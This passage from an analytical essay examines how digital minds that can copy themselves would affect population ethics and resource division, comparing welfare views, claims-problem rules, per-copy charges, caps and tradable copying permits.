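On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more welfare. This implies that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is the best-known objection to the view. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* compares ten billion flourishing people with a far larger number of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. The copying contest is a small version of the same choice, with four minds at 15.8 each or 750 at 0.58 each. Parfit's comparison allows as many lives as it takes to raise the total, but the contest has a fixed surplus, so each new mind takes units from the others, and beyond 500 instances the total falls.

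On the average view, the contest is a disaster. But adding a fifth mind with a welfare of 14 would also be a mistake on this view, even if the other four lost nothing, because it would lower the average. In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) recalls Parfit's objection that, if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, people deciding whether to have children would first have to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

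Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a different way. As Thornley explains, they subtract a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding the lives up. If that amount is 1, the total is −317, the same as in the earlier case where a life needed more than 1 unit beyond upkeep to be good. The 750 instances had bad lives in that case, whereas here their lives are worth living but, on these views, too poor to make the world better. Evidence about how ems feel could settle whether their lives are bad, but not whether a life worth living can be too poor to make the world better.

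Prioritarians count a gain in welfare for more when it goes to someone with less of it, but their view can still favor creating many poor copies. Hong represents this priority by taking the square root of each individual's welfare before adding. With the lower bar, his formula makes 750 the best number of instances, which is coincidentally where the four lineages stop. The formula favors creating many minds with a little welfare each because it gives extra weight to the first bit of welfare in every life.

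Person-affecting views start from the idea that morality concerns making people happy and gives no reason to create happy people. On a strict version, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The copying makes the four originals much worse off, and the copies cannot count as winners if, as Hong explicitly assumes, existing is no better for them than never having existed. A reply in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, probably Hanson's own, took the opposite side, arguing that universal abundance requires strong limits on population growth, and so means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist.

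The strict person-affecting view also has awkward consequences. In an example from Hong, exploiting the environment raises the welfare of people alive now from 100 to 110 and leads to a future generation with welfare of 50. Conserving it leads to a different set of future people with welfare of 100. Exploiting it harms nobody, because the people at 50 would never have existed otherwise, yet most people think it is the wrong choice. Weaker person-affecting views therefore treat harm to particular people as one consideration among several. On these views, the 433 units of total welfare could outweigh the originals' loss.

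Shulman and Bostrom also describe asymmetric views, on which a bad life counts against creating it but a good life does not count in favour. On such views, the 746 new instances count strongly against the copying under the higher bar, but do not count in its favour under the lower one. This applies only before the copies exist. Once they do, their welfare matters on person-affecting views like anyone else's. An authority that held such a view could refuse to encourage copying and still feel bound to support the copies afterwards, which would reward a lineage for having made them.

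### Minds designed to need little

A digital mind might need very few resources to be happy. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could reduce these effects in digital minds. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind might need even less to fare well. They imagine a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. Some philosophers would deny that fulfilling such wishes adds to welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could also make minds with more ordinary wishes, such as for friendship or achievement, that virtual reality could satisfy with few resources.

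Suppose that an instance with resources y beyond upkeep has a welfare of 1 + √y, so that one at bare upkeep has a welfare of 1. Total welfare is then highest at about 854 instances, slightly more than the contest's 750. Even 1,000 instances at bare upkeep would have a total welfare of 1,000, compared with 67 for four minds that never copied.

It is less certain whether lineages would make such minds. An employer has some reason to want contented workers, and Caplan expected employers to copy mainly humble workaholics who serve without complaint. But under a per-head rule, a lineage receives as much for a miserable instance as for a happy one. It would make contented minds only if it cared about their contentment or if they happened to be cheaper to run.

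A lineage can also gain by running two half-speed minds on the hardware for one, because this doubles its claims. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a longer life should be measured in experienced time rather than clock time. By that measure, two half-speed minds together live no more in a day than one mind at full speed.

Lineages could also run smaller minds. Whether that would raise total welfare depends on how welfare grows with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, a given amount of resources produces the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. A contest for shares pushes lineages towards small minds in both cases.

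Copies might also have short lives, since deleting an old mind and loading a newer one takes almost no time. Hanson thought ems might come to see the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. On his account, only the experiences since the last copy would be lost. Shulman and Bostrom take the loss more seriously. If dying young is a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived for centuries, rapid replacement makes a crowded world less valuable, even if its members are cheerful.

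### Exact duplicates

The welfare totals count every instance as a separate life. If an exact copy is the same person running twice, it is unclear whether the second run adds any welfare. On one view, pleasure matters wherever it occurs, so an hour of pleasure run on two machines counts as two hours. On another view, repeating an experience that is already taking place adds nothing.

If duplicates add nothing, the contest looks far worse. With the lower bar, the 750 instances contain only four distinct lives with a welfare of 0.58 each, for a total of 2.3, compared with 63 if nobody had copied. But copying produces more total welfare than not copying if each duplicate counts for at least about 14 percent as much as a distinct mind.

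Hanson pointed out that two copies are identical only at the moment of copying and then diverge as they have different experiences. He also expected members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from one another. But under a per-head rule, a lineage has no reason to pay for variety. If the cheapest way to run a thousand copies is to give them all the same inputs, they could remain duplicates indefinitely while collecting a thousand shares.

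### Group prioritarianism

If digital minds turned resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do, then on the total view they could have a claim to all resources. Hong imagines that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing the human with these minds makes the world better on the total, average and prioritarian views, and usually on critical-level views. The same is true of each further replacement, until no humans are left. The average view counts heavily against poor copies, but it favours replacement here because these minds are so well off.

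His alternative, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to groups with less total welfare. With two groups, the value of an outcome is

g(welfare of humans) + g(welfare of digital minds)

where g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose that digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent of the resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share falls to about 0.01 percent, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom had suggested as a compromise. They argued that 99.99 percent of the resources would be nearly as good as all of them from a total utilitarian's point of view. Humans, for their part, might find 0.01 percent of an astronomically rich future nearly as good as having the whole.

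If g is a logarithm, the best division gives each group half, however efficient the digital minds are. Their efficiency then adds the same amount under every division, so it doesn't affect which division is best. A lineage could therefore no longer enlarge its group's share by making its minds more efficient.

Hong admits that the view can have harsh implications for large, poor populations. He imagines a vast group whose lives are barely worth living and a handful of very wealthy royals. A scarce resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the vast group or create one more royal with a decent life. If g levels off sharply enough, the view implies that creating the royal is better. Many poor copies could be in the same position as the vast group.

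The value of the world also depends on how minds are divided into groups. With g as the square root, a group with a total welfare of 1,000 contributes about 32 to that value. If the same minds count as two groups with a total welfare of 500 each, they contribute about 45, though none of them is better off. To avoid this result, Hong holds that populations containing different groups cannot be ranked against each other. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that creating a new group by oppressing some people would not make the world worse.

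He leaves a full theory of groups to others, but suggests that the relevant divisions are those that help explain large differences in welfare. An authority dividing resources would need a more definite criterion. Under the logarithmic version, a lineage sharing a surplus with humans would get two-thirds of it instead of half if it could pass itself off as two groups.

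## The case for shares that do not grow with the number of copies

Lineages compete to make poor copies only because the share rule rewards numbers, whether the resulting crowd is a loss or a gain. One response is to give each lineage the same total however many instances it runs. Its copies would then take nothing from other lineages, which would have no need to copy themselves in defense. This would eliminate only the copies made to capture a larger share. Lineages might still copy themselves for company or for paid work, and a copy that earns 3 units and needs 1 for upkeep is worth making under any share rule.

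### What a new copy adds to its lineage's total

In the opening case, four lineages divide 1,000 units and one of them makes a copy. The table shows the copier's total under four share rules. The last column shows how much of the surplus goes to upkeep when all four lineages can copy freely, each instance uses 1 unit, and the lineages care only about the units they have left.

| Share rule | Copier's total before | Copier's total after one copy | Surplus spent on instances |
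|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head (r = 1) | 250 | 400 | 75% |
| By the square root of numbers (r = 0.5) | 250 | 320 | 37.5% |
| Fixed share per lineage (r = 0) | 250 | 250 | 0.4% |
| In proportion to a claim that copies divide | 250 | 250 | 0.4% |

The square-root rule is a compromise. A lineage of 100 instances gets ten times as much as a lineage of one, so each of its members gets a tenth of what the lone mind gets. The rule halves the waste, but with very many lineages the contest still uses up about half the surplus.

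A fixed share per lineage removes the motive to copy for a larger share, and the 0.4 percent is just the upkeep of the four originals. Shares in proportion to claims have the same effect without treating all lineages alike. Suppose one lineage has a claim of 400 units, because it contributed more to the surplus, and the other three have claims of 200 each. If the large claimant makes three copies and the four instances divide its claim, each has a claim of 100 and together they still receive 400.

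### Splitting a claim

Economists call this kind of division a claims problem, in which several parties have claims on a resource too small to satisfy them all. The standard example is a bankrupt firm whose debts exceed its assets. Barry O'Neill began the formal study of such problems in 1982, but the rules for solving them are much older. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, credits the proportional rule to Aristotle and two others to Maimonides.

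The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, but never more than they claim. Constrained equal losses takes the same amount off every claim, but never leaves anyone with less than zero.

Suppose two lineages each claim 80 units of a surplus of 100. Constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and the proportional rule all give them 50 each. If one lineage then copies itself and splits its claim equally between its two instances, the claims become 80, 40 and 40. Under constrained equal awards, each claimant gets 33.3 units, so the copying lineage's total rises to 66.7. Under constrained equal losses, each claimant gets 20 less than it claims. The other lineage gets 60 and the two instances get 20 each, so the copying lineage's total falls to 40. Under the proportional rule, each claimant gets 62.5 percent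 of its claim, so the copying lineage's total stays at 50.

The gap between the two rules widens when the claim is divided among more copies. With four instances claiming 20 each, the copying lineage gets 80 units under constrained equal awards and 32 under constrained equal losses. More copies would not raise its total above 80, because neither rule gives a claimant more than it claims, whereas equal division per head has no such limit.

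Real creditors can do something similar. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) gives the example of a bank that divides its claim among its subsidiaries. Creditors can also merge claims, as when a husband and wife present themselves as a single creditor. For a broad family of rules, de Frutos proved that creditors never gain by splitting a claim if each further unit of the claim brings in at least as much as the unit before it, and never gain by merging claims if each further unit brings in at most as much.

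Whether a claimant gains by splitting its claim can also depend on how scarce the resource is. The Talmud rule resembles constrained equal awards when the resource covers less than half of the total claims, and constrained equal losses when it covers more. In an example from de Frutos, creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 units from an estate of 400. The largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 by splitting its claim into two claims of 200. If the estate is worth 700, the largest creditor no longer gains by splitting, but the two smallest creditors can raise their joint total from about 167 to 200 by merging. A lineage under the Talmud rule would therefore have a reason to divide its claim among copies only when the resource is scarce.

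### Why only the proportional rule resists both splitting and merging

The central theorem of this literature is that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both splitting and merging, meaning that when two claimants merge their claims, or one claimant splits a claim in two, their combined award stays the same. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) prove it in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* under mild conditions. Each claim is a single number, and there are at least three potential claimants. The rule must cover every group of them and every way of dividing a given total of claims. It must also distribute the whole resource and give no one a negative amount.

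Earlier versions needed more assumptions. O'Neill also assumed that claimants' names do not matter, that for at least some claims a slight change does not make awards jump, and that removing someone with a claim of zero does not change the others' awards. Youngsub Chun showed in 1988 that the assumption about zero claims was unnecessary. De Frutos then replaced the remaining two with the condition that nobody gets a negative amount. All three assumed an unlimited supply of potential claimants, which the proof by Ju and colleagues does not need.

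A small example shows why the theorem holds. Two claimants have claims of 100 and 60 on a resource of 80 units, and they split their claims into pieces of 20, which makes five pieces and three. De Frutos shows that a rule that resists splitting and merging must treat equal claims equally, so each of the eight pieces gets 10 units. Since splitting must not change anyone's total, the original claimants must get 50 and 30, which is the proportional division. For claims with no common unit, smaller and smaller pieces lead to the same result.

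Equal division per head passes part of this test. Ju and colleagues point out that nobody in a fixed group can gain by moving claims between members, because the rule ignores claims. But if the group can grow, the rule gives a full share to any newcomer, even a copy whose claim is zero.

The theorem's conditions are stronger than needed to stop lineages from copying for a larger share. The constrained equal losses rule also removes the gain from splitting, and *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* (Ju, 2003) characterises rules that resist splitting alone. Such rules can, however, penalise useful copying. In the example, the lineage loses 10 units if its copy takes half the claim, even if the copy would have done valuable work. The lineage can avoid the loss by keeping the whole claim in one name and supporting the copy from it. But separate lineages can gain by pooling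 their claims in the same way, so the rule encourages alliances.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, found the same trade-off in rules for rewarding miners, the operators of the computers that keep Bitcoin's records. If rewards are proportional to the square of computing power, miners lose by splitting but gain by merging. Any two of three equal miners could raise their joint share from two-thirds to four-fifths by merging. If rewards are proportional to the square root of computing power, miners gain by splitting instead. One of two equal miners could raise its share from a half to two-thirds by spreading its power over four accounts. A square-root rule for lineages has this weakness too, since a lineage of 100 instances would increase its weight tenfold if it could pass as 100 lineages.

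### When each copy brings a new claim

The proportional rule protects other lineages only if copies divide a claim that already exists. For example, if a lineage paid for part of a power station, its claim to the electricity does not grow when it copies itself. But claims based on need do grow with copying. If a mind needs 80 units to live decently, an exact copy needs another 80.

The next table uses the earlier example of two lineages that each claim 80 of 100 units. It shows the copying lineage's total after one copy. Without copying, that lineage's total is 50 under every rule.

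| Share rule | Original and copy claim 40 each | Copy brings a new claim of 80 | Copy brings a new claim of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Proportional | 50 | 66.7 | 75 |
| Constrained equal losses | 40 | 66.7 | 93.3 |

When the copy brings a new claim of 80, all three rules give the same result as equal division per head, and the contest returns. The theorem still holds, because it covers only changes that leave the total of all claims the same, and here the total rises from 160 to 240.

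A lineage could gain even more by designing copies with expensive needs. Of the three rules, constrained equal losses is the worst for a lineage that splits its claim, but it gives the largest reward for creating a needy mind. Only constrained equal awards gives nothing for the extra need.

Copying multiplies many of the entitlements that people consider basic. If every mind has a right to a vote or a basic income, each new copy adds another vote or income. Several proposals for digital minds would instead require copies to divide such entitlements among themselves.

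### Proposals for digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their voting power with their duplicates. A person and their 999 copies would then have one vote in total, or a thousandth of a vote each. They argue that if this would be acceptable for humans who could copy themselves, it may also be acceptable for digital minds that can.

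Their compromise of 99.99 percent of resources for digital minds and 0.01 percent for humans also works as a fixed share. The human part would stay the same however many copies digital minds made, though lineages could still compete over the rest. Humans would get 0.1 of 1,000 units. In the earlier example of one human and two copying lineages, the human kept more than that (2 units) when an instance cost 1 unit, but less (0.02) when it cost 0.01. Unlike a share per head, the fixed share would not shrink if copying became even cheaper.

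Shulman and Bostrom think such a division is easier to describe than to maintain, because digital minds would outnumber and outpace the people it protects. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the division.

The blog post *3. Uploading* proposes a similar rule for uploads, or ems, that counts the original biological person. An upload that duplicates itself still has one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which its copies must divide or assign among themselves. If the biological original is still alive, that person shares them too. *After Alignment*, a dialogue between RogerDearnaley and Herd, describes a version with one vote per original human and none for AIs. A variant from another forum discussion would give each AI model one share to split among all its instances and successors.

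Votes are easier to divide among copies than rights are. A thousandth of a vote still adds to a total, but it is hard to say what a thousandth of a right against torture would be. Removing the incentive to copy does not require dividing such rights, because lineages compete for things that one gains at the expense of others, such as resources or influence over an election. Every copy could have full protection against torture without giving its lineage a larger share of either.

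In an online discussion of societies of ems, one participant proposed making each lineage a single citizen. Each lineage would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. It would have to support all its members and could govern itself as it liked. Another participant asked what would happen to a copy whose lineage mistreated it, or one that had changed too much to belong. If a departing copy received a new citizen's share, lineages could gain by making copies and sending them away. The proposer suggested a yearly limit on departures, tied to economic growth. Copies beyond the limit would have to wait, perhaps switched off, until a place became free.

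### Three legal readings of the same copy

Whether a copy divides an old claim or brings a new one can depend on how the law classifies it. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, built a small simulation to show how much the classification can vary. Sixteen providers own software that plans routes, and each program has one exact copy. Eight customers post 64 paid tasks, which compete for four slots of computing time. The researchers ran the same tasks under three sets of rules:

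- **New supplier.** Each copy enters the market as an independent provider. It owes its own work and collects its own pay.
- **Licensed capacity.** Copying creates no new participant. A temporary worker with no account does each task and then disappears, and the original owner collects the payment.
- **Successor.** The copy splits off from the original and inherits its standing commitment to do the work, but not its account balance. The whole lineage owes each task, and the member that performs it collects the pay.

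The routes, results and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was lower under licensing. There were 40 participants when copies were suppliers, 40 when they were successors, and 24 under licensing, plus 64 short-lived workers that never had accounts.

If someone then divided a surplus equally among the participants, the eight customers would together get a third of it under licensing and a fifth under the other two sets of rules, although the same copying had taken place. Gurney and Morstatter did not simulate such a division. They state that nothing in their simulation bears on efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism, and no agent in it decides whether to copy itself. Their results therefore show that these arrangements can run, but not how lineages would behave under them.

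Licensing limits the number of participants by giving the temporary workers no claim. That may be harmless for a route planner, but a digital mind in the same position would depend entirely on the owner's goodwill.

### Copies left poor by their lineage

If each lineage received a fixed share of 250 units, one lineage could copy itself until it had 250 instances with 1 unit each, just enough to keep them running. Another lineage might be a single mind with all 250 units. The poor copies did not choose to exist, and they may be no less deserving than the single mind. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that minds which function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Equal status makes so large a gap hard to defend, even if it does not require equal shares.

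Equal shares per head would not necessarily help, because the contest to make more copies still leaves every instance almost as poor. A fixed share for each lineage at least means that its extra copies take resources only from its own members, which matters if lineages care about their members.

In one version of the earlier welfare example, each lineage tries to maximise its own members' total welfare. Under a fixed share, with the lower bar for a life worth living, each lineage then runs 125 instances. Together they run 500, which maximises total welfare. The table compares this with the per-head rule, and its second row uses the higher bar.

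| Life worth living above | Instances, per head | Total welfare, per head | Instances, fixed shares | Total welfare, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare upkeep | 875 | 331 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 unit beyond upkeep | 388 | 99 | 146 | 207 |

Fixed shares look less attractive if lineages care only about units left over. Lineages then make no copies, and with the lower bar, total welfare is far lower than in the contest. Someone who thinks more total welfare is always better would have to prefer the contest in that case, despite the waste.

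Fixed shares also do not protect the members of a lineage that copies eagerly. If one lineage makes 250 instances and the other three stay at one each, the other three lose nothing, but almost 99 percent of all minds live at bare upkeep.

An authority could guarantee every instance a minimum, say 2 units. But if the minimum came from the common surplus, copying would again increase a lineage's total share, as it does when a government promises a basic income per head. The guarantee avoids this only if the lineage that makes a copy has to fund that copy's minimum itself.

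Another possible reply is that copies might accept the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom think protecting the human share would be easier to justify if new digital minds endorsed it, but they also ask whether designing minds to agree is objectionable. The same doubt applies to a lineage that designs its copies to be content with very little.

### Founders and latecomers

Fixed shares favour the lineages that exist when the shares are set. If four lineages each hold a quarter of the surplus forever, an independent mind created later gets only what it can earn or persuade them to give. If newcomers' work then doubles the surplus from 1,000 to 2,000 units, each founding lineage's quarter grows from 250 to 500 units without any effort by that lineage, and the extra 250 are rent.

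Shulman and Bostrom defend a protected share for humans as a practical compromise. They compare it to the support societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they warn against adopting a special privilege for humans too quickly, because people have used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

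Some versions are more open to newcomers. The founders could keep fixed amounts instead of fractions, so that growth went to whoever produced it. Shares in proportion to contributions would let newcomers earn claims. Neither version helps newcomers that can contribute little. Setting aside part of the surplus for new lineages would help them, but it would also reward a lineage for passing off its copies as newcomers.

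### Competition for whatever the share depends on

Removing the reward for copies may lead lineages to compete over something else, as Bitcoin miners compete over computing power. Miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the currency's records and collects a reward. Each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Spreading that power over a thousand accounts doesn't improve the chance, so the reward scheme is splitting-proof.

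Leshno and Strack (2020) show in *Bitcoin* that any protocol in which miners are anonymous and have no incentive to consolidate or to take on several fake identities must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin. In a model by Chen and colleagues, the proportional rule is likewise the only one that pays out the whole reward, never charges miners, does not depend on their names, and resists both splitting and a weak form of collusion.

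Yet Bitcoin is expensive to run. In the first version of their paper, Leshno and Strack (2019) attribute wasteful energy use and most of the miners' costs to the random selection of winners. A miner gains nothing from extra accounts, but extra computing power increases its share just as extra instances do under a per-head rule, so the earlier formula for waste applies with computing power in place of copies.

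Chen and colleagues also consider rules that withhold part of the reward. An authority might hope to discourage the race by paying out less as total computing power rises. Their conditions rule this out, because a miner could then gain by hiding some of its power. But an authority that aims to reduce waste may want miners to have a reason to run fewer machines, so it might do better to drop the condition that miners must not gain by hiding power.

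Both papers find a further problem when miners dislike risk. If one winner takes the whole reward, cautious miners want to pool their computing power and share the proceeds, and no winner-take-all rule can remove that motive. Chen and colleagues show that dividing each reward in fixed proportions solves the problem. A group of digital minds could likewise avoid it by dividing the surplus instead of holding a lottery for it.

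Some competition would be welcome, because lineages would have a reason to produce more if shares depended on contributions to the surplus, though they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they had produced. If shares depended on need, lineages could design needier minds, as the example with a claim of 160 showed. If a political body set the size of each claim, lineages would spend resources lobbying it, which is the kind of spending Tullock first had in mind.

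A contest of this kind cannot arise if shares depend on something nobody can still change, such as which lineages existed on a past date. But this kind of rule also favours founders the most, and it works only if nobody anticipated the date. If four lineages learn that next year's head count will settle their shares permanently, they will copy themselves until then as they would under a per-head rule. They will have even more reason to do so, because the count will also decide their share of every later surplus.

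## The case for charging for copies or capping their number

Giving each lineage a fixed share may not be possible. The law may promise every mind an equal share, people may think justice requires equal shares, or people may not agree on where one lineage ends and the next begins. A government could then keep equal shares per head and either charge lineages for each copy or limit how many they may create.

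Shulman and Bostrom support this approach with a thought experiment. Suppose humans could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few people who created huge numbers of children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or a government might issue reproductive permits up to a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for these humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds, which could actually reproduce that fast.

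Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively argue that freedom of reproduction needs adapting to minds with superhuman reproductive powers, much as campaign finance laws restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. At human birth rates, a universal safety net might need rules on reproduction only in the very long run, but with digital minds it would need them almost at once. Apart from the concern about shares, they suggest the rules should also prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, because firms and states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathies.

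### A bond for the copy's needs

A bond that covers a copy's upkeep prevents destitution. If a lineage abandons its copy, the authority can use the bond to keep the copy running, and the public pays nothing.

The bond does not stop the race for shares. In the opening case of four minds and 1,000 units, the first extra copy still brings its lineage 150 units. The copying cost c already includes upkeep, so the bond only makes the lineage pay for upkeep in advance. Four lineages with c = 1 would run 750 instances with or without the bond.

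The bond works better in the thought experiment because the reactor parents cannot support their children. A copy that collects a share can support itself, so a lender would probably advance the bond. In his essay on uploads, Hanson described a similar loan, in which a copy borrows the price of its own brain and body.

A much larger bond would discourage copying. Suppose the surplus of 1,000 units arrives every year and c is one year's upkeep. If a lineage must deposit 180 units for each instance, and the authority keeps the 5 percent interest, each instance costs its lineage an extra 9 units a year even though the deposit is refundable.

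The bond's effect also depends on which needs it covers. If the earlier promise of 10 units per head is paid every year, a bond that covers only upkeep still leaves a profit of 9 units a year on every copy. A bond that funds the whole payment removes the profit, and at 5 percent interest it would have to be 200 units per copy.

### A charge for each instance

An authority could get the same result more directly by charging t units a year for each instance. Lineages then stop copying when another instance brings in c + t, and the earlier formula becomes

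N = S(m − 1)/(m(c + t))

With S = 1,000, m = 4, c = 1 and t = 9, the lineages run 75 instances instead of 750, and upkeep uses 7.5 percent of the surplus instead of 75 percent. The lineages also pay 675 units in charges, so they still spend 750 units in total and have 62.5 left each, the same as without the charge. But the 675 units are not used up. If the authority divides them equally among the four lineages, each ends up with about 231 units, close to the 249 it would have had if nobody had copied.

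Raising the real cost of an instance to 10 units would also cut the number of instances to 75, but all 750 units would be used up. An authority that wants to discourage copying should therefore collect payments rather than impose obstacles such as long applications or pointless computation.

The charge also continues to limit the number of copies when copying becomes cheaper. If c falls to 0.01, the lineages run about 83 instances, compared with 75,000 without the charge. They gain little by switching to smaller or slower minds, because each one still costs 9 units.

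The authority must not return the revenue per head, because each instance would then get back the 9 units that its lineage had paid for it, and the lineages would run 750 instances again. Returning half the revenue per head would halve the effective charge and result in about 136 instances.

Returning the revenue per lineage is safe only if nobody can start a new lineage. In the earlier example, where entry costs 10 units, ten lineages enter and use up the whole surplus. With a charge of 9 units per copy, ten still enter, but they use only 90 units on upkeep and 100 on entry, and the other 810 go to the authority. If the authority splits the revenue equally among all lineages, more will enter to collect a share until there are about 90, which together use about 900 units on entry alone. The revenue has to go to recipients that nobody can multiply, such as the founding lineages, or to something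 that benefits everyone, such as research.

Even then, lineages might spend resources lobbying over the 675 units. If four lineages competed for those units on the same terms as they compete for the surplus, they would waste about 506 units.

How high to set the charge depends on what makes a copy's life worth living. The next table uses the two earlier welfare measures and assumes that the revenue goes back to the four lineages in equal amounts, and that each lineage spreads its share among its members.

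| Charge per instance | Instances | Surplus used on upkeep | Total welfare if lives are good above bare upkeep | Total welfare if lives are good above 1 unit beyond upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 75% | 433 | −317 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50% | 500 | 0 |
| 4.14 | 146 | 14.6% | 353 | 207 |
| 9 | 75 | 7.5% | 263 | 188 |

If lives just above bare upkeep are good, a charge of 9 leaves less total welfare than no charge, even though it saves most of the surplus. On that view, the best charge is about half a unit. If lives must clear the higher bar to be good, a charge of 9 is somewhat too high but far better than none.

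### Caps and tradable permits

A cap sets the number of instances and lets the cost adjust. If the authority allows each of the four lineages 20 instances, the total is 80, upkeep uses 8 percent of the surplus and each lineage has 230 units left. The total stays at 80 even if the surplus grows. Under a charge of 9, a tenfold rise in the surplus would raise the number of instances from 75 to 750 unless the authority raised the charge too.

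Some limits only slow copying. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists bans, rate limits and monitoring requirements among the ways governments could hold back the growth of digital minds. If each lineage could make one copy a month, the four together would still reach 750 instances after about fifteen and a half years. The delay might give a government time to change the share rule, but the lineages would still have a reason to copy.

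A fixed cap also treats all copies alike. Suppose every copy under the cap of 80 collects 12.5 units and uses 1, and one lineage's copies also earn 5 units each from useful work. A permit for another copy is then worth 11.5 units to most lineages and 16.5 to that one. If lineages can trade permits, the productive lineage will buy some from the others. Each permit sold this way adds 5 units of output without increasing the number of copies.

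Boulding (1964), in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, proposed such a market for human births. Every girl would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, divided into units called "deci-children", and a woman with ten units could have one legal child. He expected "the rich and the philoprogenitive" to buy units from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts". He thought incomes would become more equal because the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would have fewer children.

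No country has tried tradable birth permits, though many have used tradable permits for pollution and fishing. De la Croix and Gosseries (2006), in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, modelled the idea and found that Boulding was only partly right. In their model, the poor start with more children than the rich. If permits are cheap, the poor want more children than their allowance covers, so they buy permits from the rich. They have fewer children and sell their spare permits only if permits are expensive. When the model was applied to 158 countries, trading favoured rich countries under a moderate cut in births, because permits were cheap, and favoured poor countries under a larger cut. Overall, poor countries gained more than rich ones from both policies, because lower fertility also had other effects.

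A human who cannot copy would always be a seller of permits. Suppose a human and two lineages share 1,000 units equally per head, and an authority gives each of the three 30 permits. If all 90 permits are used, each claimant gets about 11 units, so a permit is worth up to 10 to a lineage. A human who keeps one permit and sells the other 29 at 5 units each ends up with about 156 units, compared with 2 in the earlier example without permits.

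### How free permits can restart the contest

The authority has to decide who gets the first permits. One common method, grandfathering, gives more permits to those who already have more of whatever the scheme limits. De la Croix and Gosseries trace the name to voting rules in the southern United States, which exempted men from poll taxes and literacy tests if their fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote. In practice these rules kept most black men from voting while letting white men vote.

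Announcing such a rule in advance sets off the same race as announcing a final head count. Suppose the authority announces that in a year it will divide 80 permits among the lineages in proportion to their numbers. Each permit lasts ten years and is worth 11.5 units a year, so together they are worth 9,200 units, ignoring interest. The year's ordinary surplus adds another 1,000. If the lineages care only about units and can borrow enough, they will run about 7,650 instances on the day of the count, ten times as many as they would with no cap. The authority must then switch off more than 7,500 minds or support them all from a surplus that does not cover their upkeep.

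De la Croix and Gosseries note that pollution schemes use figures from before the scheme was conceived. In their simulation, grandfathering hardly changed birth rates or the price of a permit, but it raised the gains of poor countries by half compared with giving everyone equal permits.

An auction also avoids the race, because past copying earns no permits. An auction of 75 permits would raise at least 675 units, the same as a charge of 9. It might raise as much as 925, because lineages bid more when a permit they fail to buy goes to a rival. But an auction favours lineages that are already rich, unless the authority gives poorer ones money to bid with. Boulding suggested such grants for people who deserved to have children but could not afford a permit.

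The authority also has to decide what happens to a permit when a mind ends. De la Croix and Gosseries describe how Heer, amending Boulding's plan in 1975, wanted to give a mother who lost a child under eighteen enough units to have another. A lineage with the same right could delete its older minds and replace them with new ones as often as it liked. But if the end of a mind never freed its permit, a lineage could not replace a mind lost in an accident. So the authority might have to investigate how each mind ended, much as it would investigate a human death.

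### The freedom to reproduce

All of these measures restrict reproduction, which many people regard as a basic freedom. De la Croix and Gosseries cite Amartya Sen's objection that coercive population policies take away people's freedom, and add that coercion can defeat the policy's own aims. Boulding thought tradable licences would leave as much liberty as any effective policy could, because anyone could still have a large family if they paid for it.

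One purpose of human reproductive freedom is to protect people's bodies and intimate lives from interference, and limiting copies need not interfere with either. But a digital mind could still care deeply about having descendants, and a charge would make its ability to have them depend on wealth. An authority could meet part of this objection by allowing each lineage one free copy and charging 150 units for each additional copy. In the opening case, each lineage would then make only its free copy. The eight instances would have 125 units each, and with c = 1 their upkeep would use 0.8 percent of the surplus.

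The reactor argument is not specific to digital minds, since a human with a reactor would face the same limits and a digital mind that took twenty years to produce a descendant might face none. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with equal moral status may still need different rules if one is much easier to copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that many human rights make no sense for digital beings, which may need other rights that humans do not.

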